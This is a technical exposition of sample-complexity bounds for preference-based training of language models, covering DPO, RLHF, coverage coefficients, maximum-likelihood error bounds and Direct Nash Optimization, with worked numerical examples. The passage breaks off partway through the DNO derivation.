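# Sample-complexity bounds for iterated preference-based policy optimisation

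## The training loop and what a sample-complexity bound says about it

Preference-based policy optimisation trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. The model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, a person or a second model picks the better response in each pair, and a training step makes the model more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. Developers often repeat the cycle, sampling each new batch from the latest version of the model. A sample-complexity bound for this procedure is a number of comparisons proven to be enough, under stated assumptions, to bring the trained model within a chosen distance of the best model that training could have returned. The number depends on the range of the rewards, on how well the sampled responses represent the good ones, and on how many candidate models training has to choose between.

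Part of the mathematics comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees how well it did. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field, and *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) cites early papers by Yue, Joachims and co-authors from 2011 and 2012. Preference-based reinforcement learning applied the same feedback to whole sequences of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks, with agents that learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) dates the earliest such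 work on language models to 2019, followed by summarisation, instruction following and ChatGPT. Theory for this setting came later. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) lists work by Zhu and co-authors (2023) among the early guarantees for learning from pairwise comparisons, and work by Xiong and co-authors (2024) among the first to treat repeated rounds.

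### One round

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on model responses. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma", while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second. These responses came from different models, but in the training loop one model writes both, since sampling it twice usually gives two different texts.

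Each label records which of the two responses won, with no score or reason. The update then raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the next round starts with new prompts and the updated model.

The theory treats the model as a policy, π, where π(y|x) is the probability that it writes the whole response y to the prompt x. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is a product of token probabilities, but most of the analysis treats the full response as one choice. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference training, which usually follows supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The policy class, Π, is the set of policies that training can return. For a language model, these are the policies given by one architecture under every permitted setting of its weights.

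### From labels to a loss on policies

A label is random, since two annotators may disagree and one annotator may waver. The usual description of that randomness is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred when both rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. As Liu and colleagues stress, the absolute level of reward therefore can't be determined from comparisons. The model is a simplification. Christiano and colleagues had to assume that their annotators answered at random 10% of the time, because people keep making some errors however obvious the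 choice. Some patterns of preference, such as cycles, also can't be explained by any assignment of rewards.

Training should raise the expected reward without wrecking the model, and the standard objective puts a price on departure from the reference policy:

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and over responses from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from the first policy, of the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the first policy to its probability under the second. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Some papers use a different letter; Liu and colleagues, for instance, use τ.

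This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives line by line. For one prompt, J_β is the average over responses from π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π. The first is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. The probability it gives each response is proportional to the response's probability under the reference policy times an exponential in its reward.

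A toy version of the president question shows how strongly the best policy depends on β. Suppose the model has only two responses, the wrong name (A) with reference probability 0.99 and the right name (B) with probability 0.01, and B's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, the best policy gives B a probability of 2.7%. At β = 0.2 it gives B 60%, and at β = 0.1 more than 99%.

Computing Z(x) for a real model would mean summing over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. Taking logs of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

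r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The probability of each label then depends on π* and π_ref alone. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) treats the policy being trained as a candidate for π* and picks the one under which the observed labels are most probable, by minimising the average over comparisons of

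−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

where y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. In the toy example at β = 0.2, B's probability has risen by a factor of 60 and A's has fallen to 0.40 of its old value; the difference in implicit reward is 0.2 × (log 60 − log 0.40), which comes to 1, the true gap. DPO therefore fits a reward model and a policy in one step, and an error in the first is an error in the second. Most of the bounds rest on that equivalence.

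### Where the comparisons come from

Let T be the number of rounds, N the number of comparisons in each, and n = TN the total. Very different procedures can have the same n, and *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by how the data arrive.

With a fixed dataset, all the comparisons exist before training begins, so T = 1 and nothing the model learns can change which responses get labels. The original DPO recipe works this way, using either pairs sampled from the reference policy or an existing public dataset.

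Batched on-policy training uses a few rounds with a large N. In each round, the current model generates thousands of pairs, annotators or a judge model label them, and training makes many passes over the batch. This is closest to large-scale practice. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of post-training, though those rounds mix several methods. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs in its preference stage.

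Updating after every label (N = 1, T = n) is easier to analyse but uses hardware inefficiently. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this version Online DPO and the large-batch version Iterative DPO. Theorems for the single-label version often carry over to batches, but a reader has to check whether a paper's "T samples" means T labels or T batches.

Procedures also differ in whether they reuse old labels. The algorithm that Xie and colleagues analyse refits the policy each round to every comparison collected so far. The one in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) fits each update to the newest batch alone.

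### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

A typical theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality of the learned policy is at most ε. Suboptimality is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. Some theorems define value as J_β, which includes the KL penalty, and others as expected reward alone. The two can differ substantially when β is large, so a bound is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

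The probability is over the randomness in data collection, which includes the prompts sampled, the responses the model generated and the preferences the annotators gave. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, if a developer repeated the entire collection and training many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would end with a policy whose average value is within 0.1 of the best. A reward gap of 0.1 is small on the Bradley-Terry scale, where the better of two responses with that gap wins 52.5% of comparisons. Because the value is averaged over prompts, the policy may still do badly on some of them.

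Proofs often bound the distance between two policies first, then use it to bound the difference in their values. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which equals the largest difference in the probability of any event. If the rewards of any two responses differ by at most R_max, two policies at total variation distance d have expected rewards that differ by at most R_max × d. Unlike total variation distance, KL divergence has no upper bound, and it can become very large when the first policy favours responses that the second almost never writes. In the toy example, the total variation distance between the reference policy and the best policy at β = 0.2 is 0.59, and the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is about 2.1.

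### Coverage

Preference labels provide no information about responses that are never sampled. In the toy example, a pair drawn from the reference policy contains both A and B with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, so only about 20 of 1,000 comparisons are between the right name and the wrong one. Nearly all the rest compare A with itself and are uninformative. If training moves the policy to 60% B and the next round samples from it, about 480 of 1,000 pairs contain both.

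The coverage coefficient C measures this. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest definition of C, which is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over prompts and responses. If the reference policy answers B with probability 0.01 and the new policy always answers B, then C = 1/0.01 = 100. An error in B's estimated reward has weight 0.01 in an average over responses sampled from the reference policy, but weight 1 in an average over the new policy's responses. Moving from the first average to the second can increase the mean squared error by a factor of up to C, and its square root by up to √C, which is why √C appears in the bounds.

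*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict definition, which averages the same ratio over responses from π instead of taking its maximum. For the policy with 60% on B, the maximum ratio is 60 and the average is about 36. The average is enough for many proofs because, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error under π is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the sampled responses, where C is the average ratio.

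Theorems also differ in which policies the data must cover. Some define C only for the good policy that the learner hopes to match, while others use the worst value over the whole policy class, which can be enormous. Song and colleagues prove that methods such as DPO, trained on a fixed dataset, need the second, stronger kind of coverage. A method that fits a reward to the same labels but samples fresh responses to enforce the KL penalty needs coverage only of policies near the reference. Coverability, a related quantity, is the coverage coefficient of the best possible sampling distribution for the class. In the toy example, sampling A and B equally often keeps every ratio at 2 or below, so coverability is at most 2 even though the reference policy's own coverage coefficient is 100. The gap between those numbers is how much deliberate exploration could improve coverage.

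### The usual shape of a bound

Most results in the field are variations on one formula:

error ≲ (range factor) × √( C × log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant that does not depend on the other quantities". Huang and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with range factor V_max × e^(2R_max), for a fixed dataset and a variant of DPO that adds the probability ratio to the logarithm in the loss. Their error excludes the KL penalty, and C is the average ratio for the policy the learner is compared with, provided the developer tunes β to suit that policy. Xie and colleagues obtain nearly the same bound for T rounds with one comparison each and an exploration bonus. Their bound has coverability in place of C and some extra logarithms of T, and their error includes the KL penalty.

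The range factor contains two ranges, R_max and V_max. R_max is the largest difference between the true rewards of two responses. It enters exponentially because the sigmoid flattens out, which makes large gaps very hard to measure from win-or-lose labels. Moving a reward gap from 0 to 1 changes the winner in 231 comparisons out of 1,000, while moving it from 5 to 6 changes about 4. At R_max = 1 the exponential is 7.4, and at R_max = 5 it is about 22,000. The ratio bound V_max limits the size of the implicit reward, and so how far any policy in the class may depart from the reference. A developer can measure and control V_max, whereas R_max is a property of the annotators' preferences.

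Choosing among more candidate policies takes more samples, and the bound accounts for this through log |Π|, the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. Doubling that number adds only 0.69 to the logarithm. A neural network with continuous weights has infinitely many settings, so for such a class the proofs replace |Π| with a covering number, the number of policies needed so that every policy in the class lies close to one of them. The failure probability δ sits inside the same logarithm, and cutting it from 5% to 0.05% adds only 4.6.

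Solving the formula for n gives the number of comparisons that suffices:

n ≈ (range factor)² × C × log(|Π|/δ) / ε².

Quadrupling n halves the guaranteed error, so reducing it tenfold requires a hundred times as many labels. With R_max = V_max = 1, C = 100, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 9.2 million comparisons, before multiplying by the unstated constant. C, ε and the squared range factor contribute factors of 100, 100 and 55, while the number of policies and the confidence level together contribute a factor of only 17.

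### Upper and lower bounds

Every formula so far is an upper bound, giving a number of comparisons that is enough for a particular algorithm under particular assumptions. The true error may be far smaller than the guaranteed level, because the proof must hold for the hardest problem the assumptions allow.

A lower bound shows that, on some problems, no method of a given kind can succeed with fewer than a certain number of comparisons. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves both upper and lower bounds for fixed datasets, and its lower bounds confirm that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable there. When the upper and lower bounds for a setting agree up to constant factors, the number of comparisons it requires is known up to those factors.

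A lower bound for one class of methods may not hold for another. Kim and colleagues show that any learner restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, where ε measures the distance from the target policy and C is a version of coverage defined on features of the responses. They then prove that on-policy DPO, with large enough batches, needs only about C × log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/ε) is about 4.6. The two results are consistent because the lower bound applies only to learners that never resample. Both assume that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

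Resampling alone does not fix initial coverage that is poor enough. Xie and colleagues construct a two-response problem in which, with a probability that does not shrink as β decreases, Online DPO remains at least 1/8 below the best value for ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds, with one comparison per round. The better response is so rare under the reference policy that the model may never generate it, and so never learn that it is better.

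### The steps of a derivation

A full derivation, from labels to a number of comparisons for a real run, goes in this order:

1. Bound the error of the preference model fitted to N comparisons, measured on pairs like those in the data. The log class size enters here.
2. Convert that error into the suboptimality of the updated policy, which brings in the range factor and the coverage coefficient.
3. Check realizability, the assumption that the policy class contains the policy the update aims at.
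4. Limit the probability ratios, by assumption, by clipping or by a penalty, so that V_max is finite.
5. Carry the one-round bound through T rounds, keeping track of how coverage changes as the sampling policy moves.
6. Add an exploration bonus if good responses are too rare at the start for ordinary sampling to find.
7. Use the KL penalty, where β is large enough, to replace the 1/√n rate with a faster one.
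8. Rework the argument for preferences that no single reward explains, if the labels call for it.
9. Put in estimates of R_max, V_max, C, the log class size and β, and solve for n.

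## Bounding the error of a preference model learned from N comparisons

Every later step of the derivation depends on the error of the fitted preference model, which is the average distance between its predicted probabilities and the true ones over pairs like those in the data. A classical maximum likelihood argument bounds this error, assuming that training chooses from a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one.

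Each candidate policy predicts a probability p that the first response in a pair beats the second, given by the sigmoid of the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy π* that maximises J_β predicts the true probability p*, so p* is among the candidates' predictions whenever Π contains π*. A candidate's log loss is the negative sum, over the N labels, of the log probability it gave to each observed label. DPO returns the candidate with the smallest log loss, which is the maximum-likelihood choice. Fitting a separate reward model minimises the same loss over a list of reward functions, and the same argument applies.

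### One wrong candidate

A wrong candidate can fit the labels as well as the truth does only by luck. To bound that luck, take one comparison and divide the probability the candidate gave to the observed label by that label's true probability. The square root of this ratio has expected value

√(p p*) + √((1 − p)(1 − p*)) = 1 − H²/2,

where H² = (√p − √p*)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − p*))² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions. It is zero when p = p* and grows as they separate. The square root matters because the plain ratio has expected value 1 however wrong the candidate is, and so would reveal nothing.

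Let h be the average of H² over pairs. Multiplying the square roots from N independent comparisons gives a product with expected value (1 − h/2)^N, which is at most e^(−Nh/2). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random number exceeds its expected value by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. Applying it to the product and taking logs gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

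N × h ≤ (candidate's log loss − truth's log loss) + 2 log(1/δ).

Suppose the true probability is 60% on every pair and the candidate always predicts 50%. Then H² is 0.0101, and each comparison shrinks the expected product by about half a percent. After about 590 comparisons, the expected product is 0.05, so the candidate has at most a 5% chance of fitting the labels at least as well as the true probabilities do.

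### All the candidates at once

Training picks its candidate after seeing the labels, so the guarantee must hold for every candidate at once, not just for one fixed in advance. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several bad events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allowing each candidate a failure probability of δ/|Π| therefore keeps the total at or below δ, and changes log(1/δ) to log(|Π|/δ). In the example, ruling out a million candidates that all predict 50% takes about 3,300 comparisons, only 5.6 times as many as ruling out one.

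The inequality now holds for every candidate, including the one that training returns. That candidate has the smallest log loss on the list and the truth is on the list too, so the difference in brackets is zero or negative. What remains is h ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N. For a label with two outcomes, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives (p − p*)² ≤ H², and therefore

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N,

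where p̂ is the prediction of the fitted model. *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on reinforcement learning, proves this result with the constant 2 and traces it to statistical work by van de Geer (2000) and Zhang (2006). Xie and colleagues follow the same steps for preference labels, with a looser final inequality that costs a factor of 8.

With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square error is at most 18 percentage points after 1,000 comparisons, 5.8 after 10,000 and 1.8 after 100,000. A cruder proof would bound the gap between each candidate's average loss on the data and its expected loss. That gap shrinks only as 1/√N, so at 10,000 comparisons the bound on squared error would be of order 0.04 instead of 0.003. The Hellinger argument gives a tighter bound because a candidate close to the truth has nearly the same loss as the truth on every label, so the difference in average loss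 that ranks the two varies little by chance.

In iterated training the comparisons are not independent, since the pairs sampled in one round depend on the labels from earlier rounds. Both *FLAMBE* and Xie and colleagues handle this by conditioning the expectation for each comparison on everything that came before it. The bound still holds, with the error averaged over all the sampling distributions used in the run. A guarantee that holds at each of T rounds has a factor of T inside the logarithm, so a thousand rounds add only 6.9 to the logarithm.

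The proof uses only once the assumption that the list contains the true preference model, to show that the difference in log loss is zero or negative. Without this assumption, the difference can grow in proportion to N, and the bound on the error no longer shrinks to zero.

### From probabilities to rewards

Policy updates depend on rewards, so the error in probability must be converted to an error in reward difference by dividing by the slope of the sigmoid. At a reward gap z, the slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), and its inverse, the slope factor, is 2 + e^z + e^(−z). The slope factor is 4 when two responses are equally good and grows roughly as e^z when the gap widens.

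| Reward gap | Better response wins | Slope factor | Labels to measure this one gap to within 0.1 | Comparisons in the general bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 510 | 87,000 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 2,200 | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 | 76 million |

Let κ be the slope factor at the largest possible gap, R_max. If the true gaps and the candidates' gaps all lie between −R_max and R_max, the mean value theorem says that two gaps differ by at most κ times the difference in their probabilities. Hence

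average squared error in reward difference ≤ 2κ² log(|Π|/δ) / N.

The last column of the table gives the solution for a root-mean-square error of 0.1, with a million candidates and δ = 0.05. The exponential dependence on R_max in bounds under the Bradley-Terry model comes from κ.

Part of that exponential growth is unavoidable. At a gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 labels, and estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 such wins, or 15,000 labels. This number grows in proportion to κ. The general bound grows as κ², and the extra factor comes from the inequality (p − p*)² ≤ H², which is very loose when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Moving a prediction from 99% to 100% produces a squared Hellinger distance about 100 times larger than moving it from 50% to 51%, but the squared error is the same.

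Published range factors can contain further slack. A candidate's implicit reward may exceed R_max, where the sigmoid is flatter. Xie and colleagues handle this with a lemma that replaces κ by 8(R_max + V_max)e^(2R_max). When the candidate's gap is within 2R_max, they use the slope at 2R_max. When it is larger, the two probabilities must differ by at least e^(−2R_max)/8, while the gaps can differ by at most R_max + V_max. V_max therefore enters linearly. With R_max = 1 and V_max = 20, the lemma gives about 1,200, whereas the slope at 20 would give 485 million. But dividing the cases at 2R_max makes the factor larger than necessary, since dividing at R_max + 1 makes the same argument work with e^(R_max) in place of e^(2R_max) and a slightly larger constant. And when R_max and V_max are both 5, the lemma gives 1.8 million, although the plain slope factor of 150 is already valid. It is therefore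 worth recomputing the factor for the ranges at hand before putting numbers into a bound of this kind.

Comparisons between closely matched responses fall outside the flat part of the sigmoid, so algorithms that choose their comparisons can remove the exponential factor in the bound by selecting such pairs.

### Only differences in reward

The bound is on reward differences because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the preference probabilities, so no number of labels can determine that constant. Doubling all the rewards would change these probabilities, so the labels do determine the scale of the rewards, in units set by how noisy the annotators are.

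The difference in reward between two responses can be learned from the data even if no annotator compared them directly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the comparisons for one prompt as a graph that links any two responses an annotator has compared. If the graph is connected, the difference between any two responses is the sum of the differences along a path between them. If the graph splits into separate groups, the differences between groups remain unknown. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, responses to different prompts are always in separate groups, so the shift can vary from prompt to prompt.

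Proofs must account for the fact that comparison labels depend only on differences in reward. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. The vectors differ only in the second feature, so no label depends on the first weight. The uncertainty about each response's own reward is therefore unlimited, while the uncertainty about the difference shrinks with more comparisons. An algorithm that penalises uncertain rewards would penalise both responses without limit. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues subtract a fixed reference feature vector before measuring uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues do the equivalent for general rewards by subtracting the average reward of a reference distribution of responses. Neither subtraction changes which policy is best.

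### Classes with infinitely many candidates

For a model with continuous weights, log |Π| is infinite, and the proof counts groups of similar candidates instead.

Candidates that predict similar probabilities can still have very different log losses, because log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the observed label approaches zero. Grouping candidates by similar probabilities is therefore not quite enough, so Zhan and colleagues use brackets. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below and one above the predictions of every candidate in a group. The upper function gives each label at least as much probability as any candidate in the group does, so its log loss is never larger than theirs, and the union bound can run over the upper functions alone. The upper function's values are not quite probabilities, since those for the two possible labels can add up to slightly more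 than 1. With brackets of width 1/N, the sum is at most 1 + 1/N, and over N comparisons these sums multiply to less than e, which changes the bound only by a constant.

*LEASE* (2024), a paper on learning from fixed preference datasets, gives a bound of the same form as before. Its lemma bounds the sum of squared probability errors by a constant times log(𝒩(1/N)/δ), where the bracketing number 𝒩(1/N) is the number of brackets of width 1/N needed to cover the class. Zhan and colleagues note that for binary labels the bracketing number is of the same order as the more familiar covering number.

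For linear rewards, the number of groups can be estimated explicitly. Suppose r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a known vector of d features with length at most L, and θ is an unknown vector of weights with length at most B. Fixing each of the d weights to within ε takes on the order of BL/ε grid values, so there are about (BL/ε)^d groups. Zhan and colleagues prove the corresponding bound, that the log of the bracketing number is at most of order d log(BL/ε). The log class size is therefore the number of weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

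This is much larger than the log of the number of candidates anyone could list. Liu and colleagues give feature dimensions of 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and 12,288 for GPT-3. With d = 4,096, BL = 1 and a million comparisons, d log N is about 57,000, compared with 14 for a million candidates. If the constant is 2, as in the finite case, the root-mean-square error in probability is at most 34 percentage points. This is a very weak guarantee, because a model that always predicts 50% is never off by more than 50 points. These dimensions apply to a reward model in which only a final linear layer is trained on fixed features. Training all the weights makes the class nominally far larger, and its effective size is much harder to estimate.

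### Upper and lower bounds for linear rewards

Linear rewards allow a sharper analysis than counting brackets. The reward difference is θ times the difference of two feature vectors, so maximum likelihood is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. Its loss is convex, and the curvature of the loss at the true weights shows directly how far the estimate can stray. Zhu and colleagues prove that, when the data vary in every direction that affects reward differences,

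root-mean-square error in reward difference ≲ κ √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

on the n pairs in a fixed dataset. This matches the general bound with d in place of log |Π|, and it avoids the factor of log N because the proof needs no union bound. At d = 4,096 and a million comparisons, that saves a factor of about 14 in the squared error. Doubling the number of features requires twice as many comparisons.

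The paper uses LB in the exponent of the slope factor, where R_max should be. The reward gap can be as large as 2LB because two feature vectors can point in opposite directions, and the paper's theorem for rankings split into pairs does use 2LB. At LB = 2.5, the slope factor is 14 with LB in the exponent and 150 with 2LB.

Good average accuracy on the data does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. In general, the data poorly determine the reward of a response they rarely include, and picking the maximum favours overestimates. They instead use pessimism, which scores each policy by the lowest value consistent with the data. The resulting policy's suboptimality, in expected reward without a KL penalty, is at most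 of order κΛ√(d/n). Here Λ measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's responses, and Λ² acts as a coverage coefficient. They also prove a lower bound of order Λ√(d/n) for every method restricted to such data, if d exceeds 6 and n is at least of order dΛ².

The two bounds depend on d, n and Λ in the same way, which settles how the error scales with those quantities, but they differ by a factor of κ. Zhu and colleagues' claim that the method is optimal up to constant factors treats the reward range as fixed. At R_max = 5, κ is about 150, and the bounds on the number of comparisons needed differ by a factor of about 22,600.

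Later work on repeated sampling leaves the same gap. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) analyses an algorithm that collects one new comparison per round, choosing pairs whose feature differences the earlier data cover poorly. The paper bounds the algorithm's total suboptimality over n rounds by about κd√n and shows that no algorithm can guarantee better than order d√n.

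| Data | Upper bound on suboptimality | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset with coverage Λ (Zhu and colleagues) | κΛ√(d/n) | Λ√(d/n) |
| One new pair per round, averaged over rounds (Jia) | κd/√n | d/√n |

An error of ε therefore requires about κ²Λ²d/ε² comparisons with a fixed dataset and κ²d²/ε² with repeated sampling. The second bound assumes nothing about coverage, and the first matches it when the fixed dataset is chosen optimally, because Λ² is then about d by a standard result in experimental design. Xie and colleagues also obtain d/√T for a linear class, where the log class size and their measure of the difficulty of exploring are each about d.

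If rewards are assigned token by token, with a separate set of d weights for each of the H positions in a response, Jia's requirement rises to κ²d²H³/ε² comparisons. The upper and lower bounds on suboptimality then differ by a factor of √H in addition to κ.

Annotators sometimes rank several responses at once. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and trained on all of them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method achieves the same √(d/n) rate as single pairs, where n is now the number of rankings. A thousand rankings of four responses yield 6,000 pairs, but the bound still uses n = 1,000 because pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Fitting the whole ranking at once is more efficient when n is large, but Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample bound for that method has an extra factor of K², which they think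 comes from a loose proof.

### Learning a reward first, or fitting the policy directly

The log class size in these bounds refers to the class of models fitted to the labels. This is the policy class for DPO and the reward class for the two-stage method, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second stage of RLHF optimises a policy against the fitted reward model. Because the reward model scores the responses, this stage takes computing time but no further labels. If the reward class is smaller than the policy class, learning the reward first should need fewer comparisons.

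*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses the suboptimality of policies learned from a fixed dataset of n comparisons with Bradley-Terry labels. It assumes that rewards are linear in d_R features and that policies' log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Suboptimality is of order √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method, which learns a reward model and then optimises a policy against it, and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. These rates omit coverage factors and a term for the effect of the KL penalty that appears in both cases.

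Taken at face value, the formulas favour the two-stage method when data are scarce and DPO when they are plentiful. With d_R = d_P = 4,096 and β = 0.1, the two formulas give equal values at about 410,000 comparisons. If the policy has ten times as many features as the reward, this rises to about 41 million. Nika and colleagues observe that language models usually have more parameters than there are comparisons, in which case the formulas favour the two-stage method.

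The different powers of n are a weaker reason to prefer either method than they appear. Suppose each reward function in the class, up to a shift, corresponds to exactly one policy in Π. Both methods then minimise the same log loss, and the second stage of RLHF has the exact solution π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. With perfect optimisation and the same β, they return the same policy. Its error cannot be of order both √(d/n) and d/(βn) as n grows, so at least one of the formulas is loose in this case. The 1/n rate comes from the curvature of the KL penalty, which an analysis of the two-stage method could also use. The √(d_R/n) rate has the advantage of holding even when β is zero, where DPO cannot be used.

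The comparison of dimensions is more robust. DPO's error grows as β shrinks, but the omitted KL term grows with β, and Nika and colleagues calculate that the best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n). DPO's error is then also of order √(d_P/n), and the two methods differ only through d_P and d_R. The policy class will rarely have the smaller dimension. For Π to contain the target, the paper requires that the policy features can reproduce every combination of the reward features, so there must be at least as many independent policy features as reward features. Any extra policy features describe policies that are not optimal for any reward in the class, and DPO has to use labels to rule out those policies.

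The size of the difference depends on the task. Nika and colleagues expect the dimensions to be similar when a whole response counts as one choice, and to differ more in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Liu and colleagues describe the usual reward model as a pretrained language model with all its weights trained and its output layer replaced to give a single score. Such a model can be as large as the policy, in which case the two-stage method has no obvious advantage in the number of labels it needs. A linear score on frozen features has only a few thousand weights and a much better guarantee, but only if the true reward is linear in those features. If the closest reward in the class is off by up to ε_app on some response, the bound for the two-stage method gains a term of 2ε_app that more comparisons cannot remove. DPO can avoid this term if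 its policy class still contains the target.

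## Turning preference-model error into policy error for one update

A preference model can be accurate on the sampled pairs and still lead to a poor policy, because the updated policy generates different responses from those in the data. An analysis can bound either the distance between the learned policy and the one a perfect update would have produced, or the lost value directly. The Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) paper by Rosset and colleagues gives a short, complete proof of the distance bound.

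### The update and the theorem

DNO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. In each round, the reward of a response is its win rate against the current policy π_t:

r_t(x,y) = the probability that y beats a response sampled from π_t.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, and they exist for any pattern of preferences, including cycles. The update aims at

π_target(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(r_t(x,y)/β) / Z_t(x),

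which has the same form as the best policy under J_β, with π_t in place of the reference policy. Rosset and colleagues write η for β. The target maximises the win rate against π_t minus β KL(π ‖ π_t). Since π_t scores exactly 1/2 on that objective, the target must beat π_t with probability at least 1/2 + β KL(π_target ‖ π_t).

In the president example, annotators prefer the right name to the wrong one 73% of the time, and the starting policy writes the right name 1% of the time. Against the starting policy, the right name therefore has a win rate of 0.729 and the wrong name 0.498. This gap of 0.231 is smaller than the Bradley-Terry reward gap of 1, so raising the right name to 60% in one update requires β = 0.046, compared with 0.2 before. The target policy beats the starting policy 63.6% of the time, and the general formula guarantees at least 59.7%.

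Let π̂ be the policy that training returns after fitting N pairs. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average over prompts of TV(π̂, π_target)² ≲ C R² log(|Π|/δ) / N,

where TV is total variation distance and R is a limit on the size of log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) for every policy in the class. Rosset and colleagues call this limit R_max, but it is a ratio bound and not a reward range: it equals V_max/β, with ratios taken to the previous policy. They also assume that Π contains the target. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses the same two assumptions to bound a total variation distance for an accelerated version of the update.

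### From win rates to log-ratios

For each sampled pair, the algorithm turns the difference in win rates into a probability, σ(r_t(x,y₁) − r_t(x,y₂)). A candidate policy π predicts this probability as

σ( β log(π(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x)) ),

and training returns the candidate with the smallest log loss. Taking differences removes Z_t(x), as it does in DPO. Standard results on log loss then limit the average squared gap between the two probabilities to order log(|Π|/δ)/N. The paper's printed inequality for this step has a slip, since its left side is an average log-likelihood, which is negative and satisfies the inequality trivially. The argument needs the learned policy's log loss minus the target's.

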